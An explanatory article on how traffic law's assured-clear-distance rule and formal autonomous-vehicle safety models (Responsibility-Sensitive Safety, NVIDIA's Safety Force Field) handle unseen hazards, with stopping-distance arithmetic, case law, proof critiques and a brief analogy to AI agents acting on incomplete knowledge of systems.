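# Conservative assumptions about unobserved state as a safety standard for autonomous agents

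## What does it mean to stop within what you can see?

The assured clear distance rule, used in traffic law and driver training, requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. The speed it allows therefore depends on how far the driver can see. On a straight, empty road in daylight, a driver may satisfy the rule at any legal speed, but in fog the same driver may have to crawl along the same road.

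Anyone who acts before seeing everything relevant, not only a driver, has to assume something about what they have not seen. Engineers of automated vehicles have expressed the drivers' rule mathematically, and it could also serve as a model for AI agents, which carry out tasks on computer systems whose full condition they often do not know. For example, an agent told to delete an old database may not know whether a live service still reads from it. Driving is the older case, and courts have worked out its details over roughly a century.

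### The rule in law

Ohio has one of the plainest statutes on this. Under the *Speed limits* section of the Ohio Revised Code, nobody may drive a vehicle too fast to "bring it to a stop within the assured clear distance ahead". Breaking this rule is negligence per se. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *Kerns v. Hale* (2024), that means the driver is liable for the resulting injury whether or not a prudent person would have foreseen it.

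Under Rule 126 of Britain's *Highway Code*, drivers should be able to "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". The word "well" adds a margin that the Ohio text lacks. Under Rule 125, a speed limit is an absolute maximum, and driving at it may still be unsafe. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to adjust his speed so that he can stop "within his range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction". The word "foreseeable" narrows the duty because it leaves room to argue about which obstructions a driver had to expect.

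German law is more detailed. Section 3 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's road traffic regulations, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), limits drivers to a speed at which they can stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be in danger, they must be able to stop within half that stretch. If fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 m, they may not exceed 50 km/h and must drive even slower if conditions require it. At a junction with a blocked view, a driver who has to give way may edge in cautiously until the view opens, so the German text also permits drivers to move in order to see more.

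Railways routinely use the half-distance version. In the United States, "restricted speed" is a speed that lets a train stop within half its operator's range of vision, and never more than 20 mph. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) gives the example of a crew that can see 20 car lengths of clear track and must therefore be able to stop within 10.

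The rule at sea is looser. *Safe speed (Rule 6)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) requires a vessel to be able to avoid collision and stop "within a distance appropriate to the prevailing circumstances and conditions". The factors to consider include visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and, for vessels with radar, the possibility that the radar will miss small boats or ice at an adequate range. Because the master has to judge what is appropriate, two competent masters could disagree about a safe speed, whereas two drivers could settle the question by measuring the distance.

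### The arithmetic of stopping

A stop has two parts. During the reaction time t the vehicle carries on at its speed v and covers v·t. Then it brakes. If the deceleration is a constant a, the vehicle takes v/a seconds to come to rest at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2a). The total is

D = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s², the car travels 13.9 m before braking begins and another 14.8 m before it stops, a total of about 29 m. The assumed deceleration is close to the official figures. The Highway Code braking distances, as reproduced by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, are 14 m at 30 mph and 75 m at 70 mph, which imply decelerations of 6.4 and 6.5 m/s². The official total stopping distance of 96 m at 70 mph allows only about 0.7 s for the driver to react, so assuming 1 s is more cautious.

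The rule uses the formula in reverse. Given a clear distance d, the highest permissible speed is the v for which D equals d:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2·a·d)

With 10 m of clear view, this comes to 6.6 m/s, or about 24 km/h. The table applies the same reaction time and braking to other distances, and its last column gives the results under the stricter duty to stop within half the view.

| Clear view | Highest speed, stopping within the whole view | Highest speed, stopping within half |
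|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 30 m | 51 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 100 m | 108 km/h | 71 km/h |

The permissible speed also depends on the brakes and the road surface. On ice or wet leaves, the deceleration a falls and the stopping distance D grows, so the permissible speed drops even though the view is the same. The German fog limit leaves a margin for this. A car doing 50 km/h with 50 m of view can still stop in time if it decelerates at only 2.7 m/s², well under half the dry-road value.

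### A parked van

Suppose a car is on a street with a 50 km/h limit and a van is parked at the kerb. The driver can see the lane, the van and most of the pavement, but not the space just beyond the van, where a child may be standing. This situation is called partial observability, which means that an agent's observations do not determine the full state of its surroundings. The child, if there is one, is part of the unobserved state, which includes everything that affects the outcome of an action but that the agent has not yet observed.

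One way for an agent to keep track of what it has not seen is to keep the consistent set, which contains every state of the world that its observations so far do not rule out. In the van example, the set includes a street with nobody there, one with a child standing still, one with a child about to run, and one with an adult unloading boxes. To update the set, the agent works out every physically possible way each state could develop, then removes the resulting states that do not fit its next observation.

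The agent can instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given the observations so far. The belief at time t is b(s) = P(s | o₁, …, oₜ), where s is a state and the o's are observations. The agent updates it with Bayes' rule as new observations arrive.

An observation can make a hidden state much more probable without changing whether it belongs to the consistent set, the states that fit everything observed so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is behind one van in a thousand, and that a ball rolls into the road half the time when a child is there and once in ten thousand times when no child is. When the driver sees a ball, the probability of a child rises from 0.1% to about 83%. But "child" and "no child" both remain possible, as they were before the ball appeared, until the driver can see behind the van.

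The assured clear distance rule uses the consistent set. A driver approaching a blind bend must allow for a fallen tree because they cannot exclude one, however rarely trees fall across that road. This makes the rule easy to apply without statistics, but the rule also treats a one-in-a-million obstacle the same as a likely one.

### Four pieces

The rule consists of a known boundary of what the driver has observed, an assumption about what lies beyond it, a fallback, and a check that the driver repeats at every moment.

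The boundary of what a driver can see is hard to judge, because a driver who sees the road surface at 60 m may not be able to recognise a person in dark clothing there. Ohio's courts separate "visible" from "discernible", which means that the mind, as well as the eye, can make the object out. The radar clauses in the rule for vessels deal with the same difficulty, because an empty screen rules out only objects large enough for the radar to detect. A driver who sets the boundary too far away can calculate the stopping distance correctly and still hit something.

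The simple rule assumes a stationary obstacle at the first point the driver cannot see. Half-distance rules assume a worse case, such as another car coming the other way on a narrow German road. If both drivers can stop within half of the stretch they share, they stop short of each other. This guarantee also depends on the oncoming driver, because half the distance may not be enough if that driver ignores the rule.

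The driver's fallback is to brake to a halt, which is meant to be safe whatever comes into view. The driver rarely needs to use this fallback in full but must always have room to do so, and the formula gives the length of road required. The fallback also assumes that a stationary car is safe, which is true on most streets but not on a level crossing.

The other pieces add up to a guarantee because the driver keeps repeating the check. Suppose that at one moment the stopping distance fits within the clear view. When the driver looks again, if the new view supports the new speed, the driver carries on. If it does not, the driver brakes, using road that the previous check found to be clear and long enough. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, provided that the reaction time in the formula covers the time between looks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the formal model for automated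 vehicles that Mobileye published in 2017, is based on similar reasoning.

American railways have had trouble with this last part. The Federal Railroad Administration describes restricted speed as "a dynamic requirement that must be constantly evaluated and adjusted as conditions change". Many trains now carry positive train control, which enforces speed limits automatically. In its restricted mode, the system commonly enforces the upper limit of restricted speed, but it does not detect standing equipment or misaligned switches. The agency found crews relying on the enforced limit instead of judging for themselves how far they could see. It listed seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 that appeared to involve a failure to keep to restricted speed. In five of them the train was moving at 20 mph or less, which was within the upper limit but, according to the agency's preliminary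 findings, too fast for what the crew could see.

### Things that move into the path

The argument from repeated checks holds only if road that was clear stays clear. This is true when the obstacle is a fallen tree or a broken-down lorry, but not when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Ohio law makes the same distinction. A driver breaks the statute only by hitting an object that was ahead in the driver's path, was stationary or moving in the same direction, did not appear suddenly, and was reasonably discernible.

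*Kerns v. Hale* was decided on this test. On a dark, wet evening in 2018, Andrew Hale hit Jeromy Kerns, a pedestrian, on a divided highway. Kerns remembered nothing of the collision. Hale testified that he first took Kerns for a deer crossing the highway, and that he was "right on top of them" by the time he saw Kerns and a companion. The Ohio Court of Appeals inferred that Kerns had been walking across the road and had appeared suddenly, and it upheld the judgment for Hale on the clear-distance claim, which had been decided without a trial. The court considered it open to dispute whether Kerns was discernible in those conditions, but the claim had already failed on the other points.

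The rule has the same gap when it comes to the parked van. The lane past it may be clear for 80 m, so a literal reading of the rule permits 50 km/h. If a child then steps out 10 m ahead, the car reaches the child before the driver's one-second reaction is over. Other duties partly fill the gap. The Highway Code has drivers try to anticipate pedestrians, particularly children who are looking the other way. In Germany, drivers must behave so as to exclude any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, above all by slowing down and being ready to brake. The German workplace-safety body BGN warns that 50 km/h can be too fast beside a row of parked vehicles solely because people may run out between them. None of this guidance gives a formula for a safe speed, because that speed depends on what one assumes about hidden people who move, which is much harder to settle than the position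 of a tree.

### Whether drivers keep the rule

Driver manuals explicitly teach the rule for night driving. For example, the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Driving at Night* tells drivers to go slowly enough to be sure they can stop within the distance they can see ahead. Evidence indicates that many drivers go faster than that.

In *Dunbar v. Beacom* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2023), Joe Beacom was driving home before dawn, in rain, on an unlit road with a 55 mph limit when he hit Erica Dunbar, who was putting out her bins. The police report gave his speed as 45 to 50 mph; he later estimated 35. His expert calculated that an average driver with headlights like his would recognise a pedestrian in grey clothing at 140 feet (43 m), or at about 176 feet based on studies of unlit roads. Rain would cut the distance by 12.6%, and oncoming glare would cut it by about 31%. On the dry-road values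 used above, a driver can stop within 43 m from roughly 40 mph. If the two reductions compound, the distance falls to about 26 m and the speed to under 30 mph, before any allowance for wet asphalt.

The expert concluded that Beacom might have had room to slow but not to stop, and gave this as a reason he could not be expected to avoid the collision. Under the plain rule, this finding counts against the driver, because someone who cannot stop within the distance at which a person becomes recognisable is going too fast. Ohio's requirement that the object be discernible makes this less clear, because darkness shortens the distance within which a driver must be able to stop but also gives the driver an excuse for failing to. The trial court accepted the expert's view, but the appeals court reversed, holding that there were genuine disputes over where Dunbar had been and whether Beacom should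 have seen her in time.

*Blind haste* (de Bellis, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) supports the same conclusion with a larger sample, though less directly. It analysed 1.2 million vehicle movements recorded by hidden monitors on 71 roads in Zurich. Speeding, defined as exceeding the limit by more than 5 km/h, became slightly more common as the light fell. It was also more common when sight distance was shorter, and in fog the share of speeding vehicles was about 7 percentage points higher. The effect of light was small, accounting for around 2% of the variation, and for most hours between 11 pm and 7 am it was not statistically significant. The study measured speed against the legal limit, not against what each driver could see, so it cannot show how many drivers were unable to stop in time. But its results make it hard to believe that drivers slow down in proportion to how much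 less they can see.

*Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* likewise found no sign that drivers slow down in darkness to compensate for seeing less. Drawing on earlier vision research, it attributes this to people misjudging how well they see at night. According to de Bellis and colleagues, the vision that guides steering keeps working in poor light, while the vision that recognises objects deteriorates badly. A driver who can still stay in the lane easily therefore gets little warning that a pedestrian at the same distance has become invisible.

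## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety make caution provable?

A driver who can always stop within the clear view will not hit a fallen tree, but another car can still hit theirs. On a busy motorway, a driver with cars on all sides cannot rule out a collision, because any of the others may swerve or brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that a car in traffic cannot have absolute safety, meaning that no accident could ever follow from what it does. A car could avoid being surrounded only by staying off such roads.

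Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a weaker guarantee that a car can meet. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver relies on reasonable assumptions about other people's behaviour instead of planning for everything they could physically do. These assumptions are limits that someone could break but that a driver may normally count on. RSS puts a number on each limit, which makes it possible to prove that certain collisions cannot happen.

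"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because test driving gives too little evidence. It puts the risk in human driving at one death per million hours and argues that society would expect a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a long test can mislead, because a car that averages one fatal crash every N hours still has about a 37% chance of completing an N-hour test without one.

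Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three aims for the model. It should be sound, meaning that it matches how people understand the duty of care. It should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not hold up traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful, but in most countries it would block the road. The model should also be efficiently verifiable. A harmless-looking move can lead to a crash much later, so the rules must allow a proof that does not trace every action far into the future.

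The model formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about limited views extends the model to hidden road users, but the method is easiest to follow when everyone is visible.

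### The safe distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. RSS defines the gap as safe if the cars do not collide even then.

The smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

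where

- v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the response time, during which the rear car has not yet begun to brake;
- a is the highest acceleration open to the rear car during the response time;
- b is the minimum rate at which the rear car then brakes;
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car must expect from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time. By the end of that time, its speed has risen to v + a·ρ, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the rear car can also use.

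In one example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² at least. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The rear car covers 31.5 m during the response time, reaches 33 m/s, and then needs another 136.1 m to stop, for a total of 167.6 m. The front car stops after 56.3 m. The safe distance is the difference, about 111 m, or 3.7 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

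The assured clear distance rule would require a longer gap because it assumes a stationary obstacle, which is equivalent to an infinite B in this formula. The last term then disappears, and the rear car needs the full 167.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an infinite B because it would prevent normal traffic flow. Their assumption about the front car's brakes shortens the gap by 56 m, but the guarantee fails if the front car stops more abruptly than assumed, for instance because it has hit something.

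### The proper response

In RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance, even if a crash is unlikely. While the gap is safe, the rear car may do anything within its limits. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must follow a proper response, which limits how it may accelerate and brake. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off.

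A car that follows these instructions never hits the car ahead, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. The proof, by induction, shows that the car begins at a safe moment and that every safe moment leads to another with no collision in between.

The proof starts when the rear car first moves off. The car has not hit anyone while parked, and the proper response allows it to move off only if the gap is safe.

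From any later moment at which the gap is safe, it either stays safe forever or eventually becomes unsafe. If it stays safe, the cars do not collide, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to zero. If it becomes unsafe, then at the first such moment it just equals the safe distance, which is by definition long enough for a proper response that begins immediately, whatever the front car does within its limits. So the cars do not collide during the response. The response ends when the gap becomes safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap before it moves. In both cases the car is back at a safe moment, and the same argument applies again.

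*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS in terms of program verification. Each rule pairs a condition on present positions and speeds with a control strategy, and starting the strategy while the condition holds must guarantee that no collision follows. The car can therefore use present measurements to establish that it can still avoid a collision, just as a driver does who keeps checking the clear view.

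This also lets engineers use RSS with a planner that is too complicated to analyse. Hasuo recommends letting the complex planner drive the car normally while a simple module monitors the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the module switches control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. The proof then depends only on these two simple parts. The weakness is that each rule applies only to a particular driving scenario, and there are a great many scenarios. Where no rule applies, the planner drives without this safeguard.

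### One vehicle at a time

RSS lets the car consider each of the other vehicles separately, so its planner doesn't have to check every combination of their movements, which would take too long in traffic with many vehicles. On a single lane, each vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. These limits never conflict, because braking at 5 m/s² for one vehicle also satisfies a requirement to brake at 4 m/s² or more for another.

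The proof by pairs works only because the duties are chosen so that they don't conflict. Suppose a car also had to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind. It could then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. Resolving such conflicts would require a calculation over all the vehicles together, and the proof by pairs would no longer hold.

The same method applies to sideways movement. Two cars are at a safe lateral distance if both can drift towards each other for the response time, then steer out of the drift, and still end up with a small margin between them. A situation is dangerous only when both the lateral and longitudinal distances are unsafe, because cars must be too close in both directions to collide. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were already side by side and one drifts towards the other,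 the proper response is to stop the sideways movement. If they were in the same lane and the gap became too short, the rear car brakes.

At junctions, the model gives one route priority over another, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to stop. When one car cannot tell which route another will take, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the first car to respond properly to every possible route, including the unlikely ones.

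If another car fails to respond properly, the rule about avoiding crashes also requires the first car to look for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision, assuming the other car carries on as it is. The manoeuvre may not violate the first car's duties towards anyone else, so it may swerve away from a reckless neighbour into an empty lane, but not into the path of a third vehicle.

### Causing a crash and being in one

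RSS guarantees that a car following its rules will never cause a crash, though the car can still be in one. If every road user responded properly and kept within the assumed limits, there would be no collisions, an outcome known in RSS as utopia. On real roads some people will not, and RSS assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond properly.

In one Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out any later and is hit, the car is not responsible, even though the pedestrian is just as badly hurt. Ohio's clear-distance statute similarly excuses a driver when someone suddenly enters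 the driver's path.

These cases are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains when a car follows the rule but one of the rule's assumptions fails. RSS defines conditions under which a crash is impossible and who is at fault when someone breaks them, but it does not estimate how large the residual risk is.

Some of the resulting verdicts look odd. Once the gap behind the front car is unsafe, that car must not brake harder than B, even in an emergency. Suppose B is 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child. If the self-driving car behind then hits the driver's car, a strict reading of the definitions makes the driver responsible and clears the self-driving car. Few people would agree, which is a problem for a model meant to match ordinary ideas of care.

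Manufacturers have an obvious interest in how liability is assigned. Hasuo points out that unclear liability exposes them to large and unpredictable costs, and that RSS would let a company show that its car had met its obligations. But RSS is only one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court could reject that interpretation without disputing the mathematics.

### A crash midway through braking

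In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the RSS distance formula for common situations, but found that it could miss a collision when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported the project.

The formula compares where the two cars stop. This is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, because the gap is then smallest at either the beginning or the end. A rear car that brakes harder can hit the front car while both are still moving. The formula misses this collision because, in the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car, slows down more quickly, and stops behind it.

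In an example using their own values, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s and the rear car can accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is 9.81 m/s². The rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at 0.7 g. The RSS formula gives a safe distance of 3.1 m, but with that gap the rear car would hit the front car 0.9 s after the front car began to brake, at a relative speed of about 13 km/h.

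To correct this, Koopman and colleagues calculate how much the gap shrinks before the two cars reach the same speed, which is when they are closest. By the end of the response time, the rear car is faster than the front car by

w = v − u + (a + B)·ρ

The corrected safe distance, in simplified form, is

d = max{d_RSS, (v − u)·ρ + ½·(a + B)·ρ² + w²/(2(b − B))}

where d_RSS is the result of the original formula. The new expression adds the shrinkage during the response time to the shrinkage afterwards, until the speeds match. It applies only if b is greater than B and w is positive. In all other cases the original formula stands. For the two cars in the example, the corrected distance is 5.3 m.

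The original proof does not cover this case. It states in passing that the rear car's minimum braking is lower than the front car's maximum braking, but the lemma does not include this condition. Hasuo, who goes through the possible patterns of the two cars' speeds one by one, calls the assumption crucial. The lemma is correct once the condition is added. The omission could still matter in practice, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting a higher b for self-driving cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If an engineer did so, the proof would not guarantee that the formula gives a safe distance behind a vehicle with weak brakes.

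### Proofs checked by computer

Two groups have since rebuilt the argument in software that checks every step of a proof. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and concluded that the published proof contained errors but its result was true. One error was to infer that two cars had not collided during an interval because the front car was ahead at both the beginning and the end. The cars' paths can cross twice in between, as with the better brakes.

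The replacement proof shows that the gap always stays larger than the rear car's braking distance minus the front car's, a quantity that is easier to handle than the safe distance. For the two cars at 30 m/s, this difference is 56 m. The gap may shrink from 111 m towards 56 m while the rear car is responding, but it cannot go below 56 m as long as both cars keep their speed. As the cars slow down, the difference changes, but the gap still stays larger than it. The proof took about 700 lines of code, and about 100 more extended the result to any number of cars in a lane.

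Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is safe. The original formula allows for a rear car that accelerates as hard as it can during the response time, although the car can measure its own acceleration. If it is holding a steady 30 m/s, the safe distance drops from 111 m to 86 m without any new assumption about the car in front. Sideways movement was harder to check and needed 64 separate cases, partly because a car can drift either left or right, whereas the following car never reverses in the basic model. The original paper treats sideways movement as a straightforward extension.

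In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, to prove the distances safe for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. They also proved the distances optimal, meaning that any shorter gap would allow a collision. This is compatible with the shorter distance from the Isabelle proof, because the optimality result concerns a car that might accelerate fully during the response time.

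Neither proof covers the crash midway through braking. Strauss and Mitsch assume that b is less than B. Crisafulli and colleagues use a single maximum braking rate for both cars, which excludes a rear car whose guaranteed braking exceeds the front car's maximum. The checked theorems are correct, but a car that brakes better than the one ahead needs the corrected formula.

The proofs also assume that the car knows where everyone is and how fast they are moving. Crisafulli and colleagues explicitly assume perfect sensors, no mistaking a car for a pedestrian, no unexpected forces on the vehicle, and road users who stay in their lanes and follow the same strategy. A proof cannot ensure that these assumptions hold on a given road, but it can help detect when they fail. Strauss and Mitsch derived monitors from their model that compare what the cars do in simulation with what the proof allows, and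 raise an alarm when the two differ. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor flagged the error before the collision.

### NVIDIA's alternative and current practice

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), published by the chip company NVIDIA two years after RSS, presents a similar model. Each road user has a safety procedure, such as braking firmly to a stop. Its claimed set contains all the places it might occupy, and when, if it brakes from its present speed and position at least that firmly but no harder than a maximum. Road users must carry out their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

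The proof is by contradiction. A claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If two sets overlapped, both road users would already have begun their procedures, so neither set could have grown into the other.

Both models give up absolute safety and make the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, but they treat forward and sideways movement differently. Nistér and colleagues calculate the two together, which lets a car edge diagonally into a slow, crowded lane before it has clear space in either direction. They argue that a model with separate forward and sideways distances cannot permit this. They also expect the maximum braking rate to be what is physically possible, whereas RSS allows a lower figure that regulators consider reasonable. In *Innovation Requires Originality*, posted about a week after the announcement, Mobileye accused NVIDIA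 of imitation and said that NVIDIA had approached it about collaborating in 2018 and then withdrawn.

Mobileye was using RSS in its fully automated test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. Researchers have continued to extend it. For example, *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) adds more detailed rules for merging and describes an open-source RSS library that works with the CARLA driving simulator and Baidu's Apollo platform. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* lists the Safety Force Field as a sample program, so developers could try it, but this doesn't show that any car on sale depends on it.

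NVIDIA's published approach to safety evidence in 2026 is mainly statistical. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues aim to show that a vehicle causes no more than one death in 10 million to 100 million hours. They combine road tests, simulation and data from customers' cars, and use formal methods in some of the tools that analyse the results. One of their sample targets is one serious conflict at junctions per 20,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without an error.

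Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to this kind of evidence in 2017. They argued that a simulator that predicts the crash rate of one driving policy may fail for another, because the new policy may confuse human drivers in ways nobody has modelled. Topan and colleagues respond to the general problem by replaying real drives in the simulator with the same software, measuring any difference, and repeating this as the software changes. The check is useful, but it cannot show how people would react to behaviour not yet tried on the road. Statistical testing does, however, cover the whole vehicle, including its cameras and its mistakes, which the RSS proofs leave out. Mobileye's own 2017 design relied on statistics for that part, using about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate the sensors.

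## What must a vehicle assume about what it cannot see?

On an ordinary street, a car often lacks the full knowledge of other road users that the RSS proofs assume. A parked van or the corner of a building can hide part of the road (occlusion), and the car may already be too close to someone who has not come into view. The fourth RSS rule requires cars to take care in such places. To work out what speed this rule allows, engineers must decide who might be in the hidden space and how fast they might move.

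The most cautious assumption is that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because a car could then never turn out of a side road beside a building. However far the waiting car can see, a hidden car could be going too fast to stop in time. With the response time, acceleration and braking from the earlier motorway example, a driver on the main road at 60 km/h needs about 67 m to stop for a car that pulls out, and a driver at 120 km/h needs about 200 m.

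### What a car may rule out

RSS treats what a vehicle cannot see in the same way as hard braking by a car in front. The vehicle plans for the worst case, but it may leave out situations that count as unreasonable under the model, which are those caused by excessive speed or by someone else's failure to respond properly.

The definition for speed depends on the exposure time, the first moment when nothing blocks the line between the car and the other road user. A situation can become dangerous before then. If a hidden car is approaching fast, the car pulling out may be too close to it for a second or more before detecting it, so its proper response begins late.

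Under Definition 24, such a situation is unreasonable if either vehicle's average forward or sideways speed, between the start of the danger and the exposure time, was outside the limits set for that direction. The limits depend on the place and on who has priority, so they can be higher for a hidden car on the main road than for one on the side road. Because the limits give hidden cars a top speed, the waiting car can edge forward slowly enough that any car within the limit comes into view before the situation is dangerous.

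The sideways limit covers a car that drifts out from beyond a parked bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a driver passing the bus to assume that nobody hidden there is cutting in, so the driver need not slow down much. Similarly, a passing car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not run into its path.

It is much bolder to assume that a hidden child will obey traffic rules than that a hidden driver will. German law lets drivers trust pedestrians to obey the rules to some extent, but *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) points out that this applies only to adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment. A driver who cannot see who is behind a van cannot tell whether that person meets this condition.

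Definition 25 deals with obstacles hidden by other traffic. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped car that the rear driver could not see. To be safe against this, the rear car would always have to keep its full braking distance from the car in front. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², that is v²/(2a) = 45 m, or 1.5 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too demanding, since drivers commonly keep much shorter gaps.

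The figure leaves out response time. If the rear car held its speed for half a second before braking, it would need 60 m. If it could instead rely on the middle car to brake at no more than 10 m/s², it would need only 15 m. The assumption about the hidden car therefore greatly affects how closely cars can follow one another.

The rear car may take the middle car's speed as a sign that the road beyond it is clear, because the middle car has its own duty to keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If it does so, it can stop before reaching the stationary car, and the rear car can stop behind it. Under Definition 25, a situation between two road users is therefore unreasonable if they could not have reached it while both kept to their duties and to physically plausible speeds.

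Definition 26 combines these into a rule. A car must respond properly to everyone it can see. It must also respond as if any hidden position might hold a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that situation would be unreasonable. Because the car is also hidden from others, it must keep its own speed within the limits they rely on.

When the middle car swerves and the rear car cannot avoid the stationary one, the model does not clearly assign blame. The rear car relied on an assumption it was entitled to make, and the middle car behaved badly but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but a court hearing a dispute over damages would still have to decide who pays.

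### When a wall blocks the view

These allowances could undermine the earlier result that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly. Lemma 6 is supposed to rule this out. It states that if all road users follow Definition 26, each behaves as if it could see all the others.

The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. Two that are 10 cm apart must be able to see each other, so the claim holds for them. For two that are further apart, the induction hypothesis is that the claim holds for every closer pair. If these two don't respond properly to each other, something must be blocking the view between them, and this is assumed to be a third road user. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it responds properly to both. Its situation with each of them is therefore reasonable, and the proof's conclusion is that the outer two must have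 been responding properly to each other.

This argument works for the three cars on the motorway, but not for the side road beside a building. It relies on whatever blocks the view having a duty to behave well, and a wall has no duties. Its starting point also fails, because two people on either side of the end of a fence can be 10 cm apart and unable to see each other. The printed proof therefore does not cover the paper's first example of a blocked view, a junction behind a building or fence.

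The conclusion still follows from a different argument. Definition 26 requires a car to respond to every hidden car that could reasonably be there. If a hidden car is actually there and stays within the assumed limits, it is one of those the first car is already responding to, so the first car is already doing what it would do if it could see through the wall.

This argument works only if the limits on the two roads leave the car on the side road some speed at which it can approach without getting into danger before it can see. If the car can see only once its bonnet is already in the main road, such a speed may not exist, and drivers on the main road would have to slow down instead. Engineers have to check this at each junction.

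The result also holds only in utopia, where no hidden child runs into the road.

### How much room a runner needs

RSS calculates a pedestrian's safe distance much as it does a car's. The pedestrian may speed up for a response time ρ, then slows to a stop. With equal rates a for speeding up and slowing down, someone moving at speed w covers

w·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (w + a·ρ)²/(2a)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a response time of 0.5 s and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. A person starting from rest then covers 0.25 m while speeding up and another 0.25 m while stopping, for a total of 50 cm, which matches their figure.

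The paper's next example is a person running at 10 km/h, for whom it gives a distance of roughly 15 m "using the same" values. The formula gives about 5 m: 1.6 m during the response time and 3.6 m while slowing down. To need 15 m, the runner would have to take about 1.5 s to respond, or slow down at only about 0.5 m/s². The 15 m figure is still in the paper's sixth version, from October 2018, which *Lane level context and hidden space characterization for autonomous driving* (2021) cites. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that applies the model to 37 types of crash, repeats the figure.

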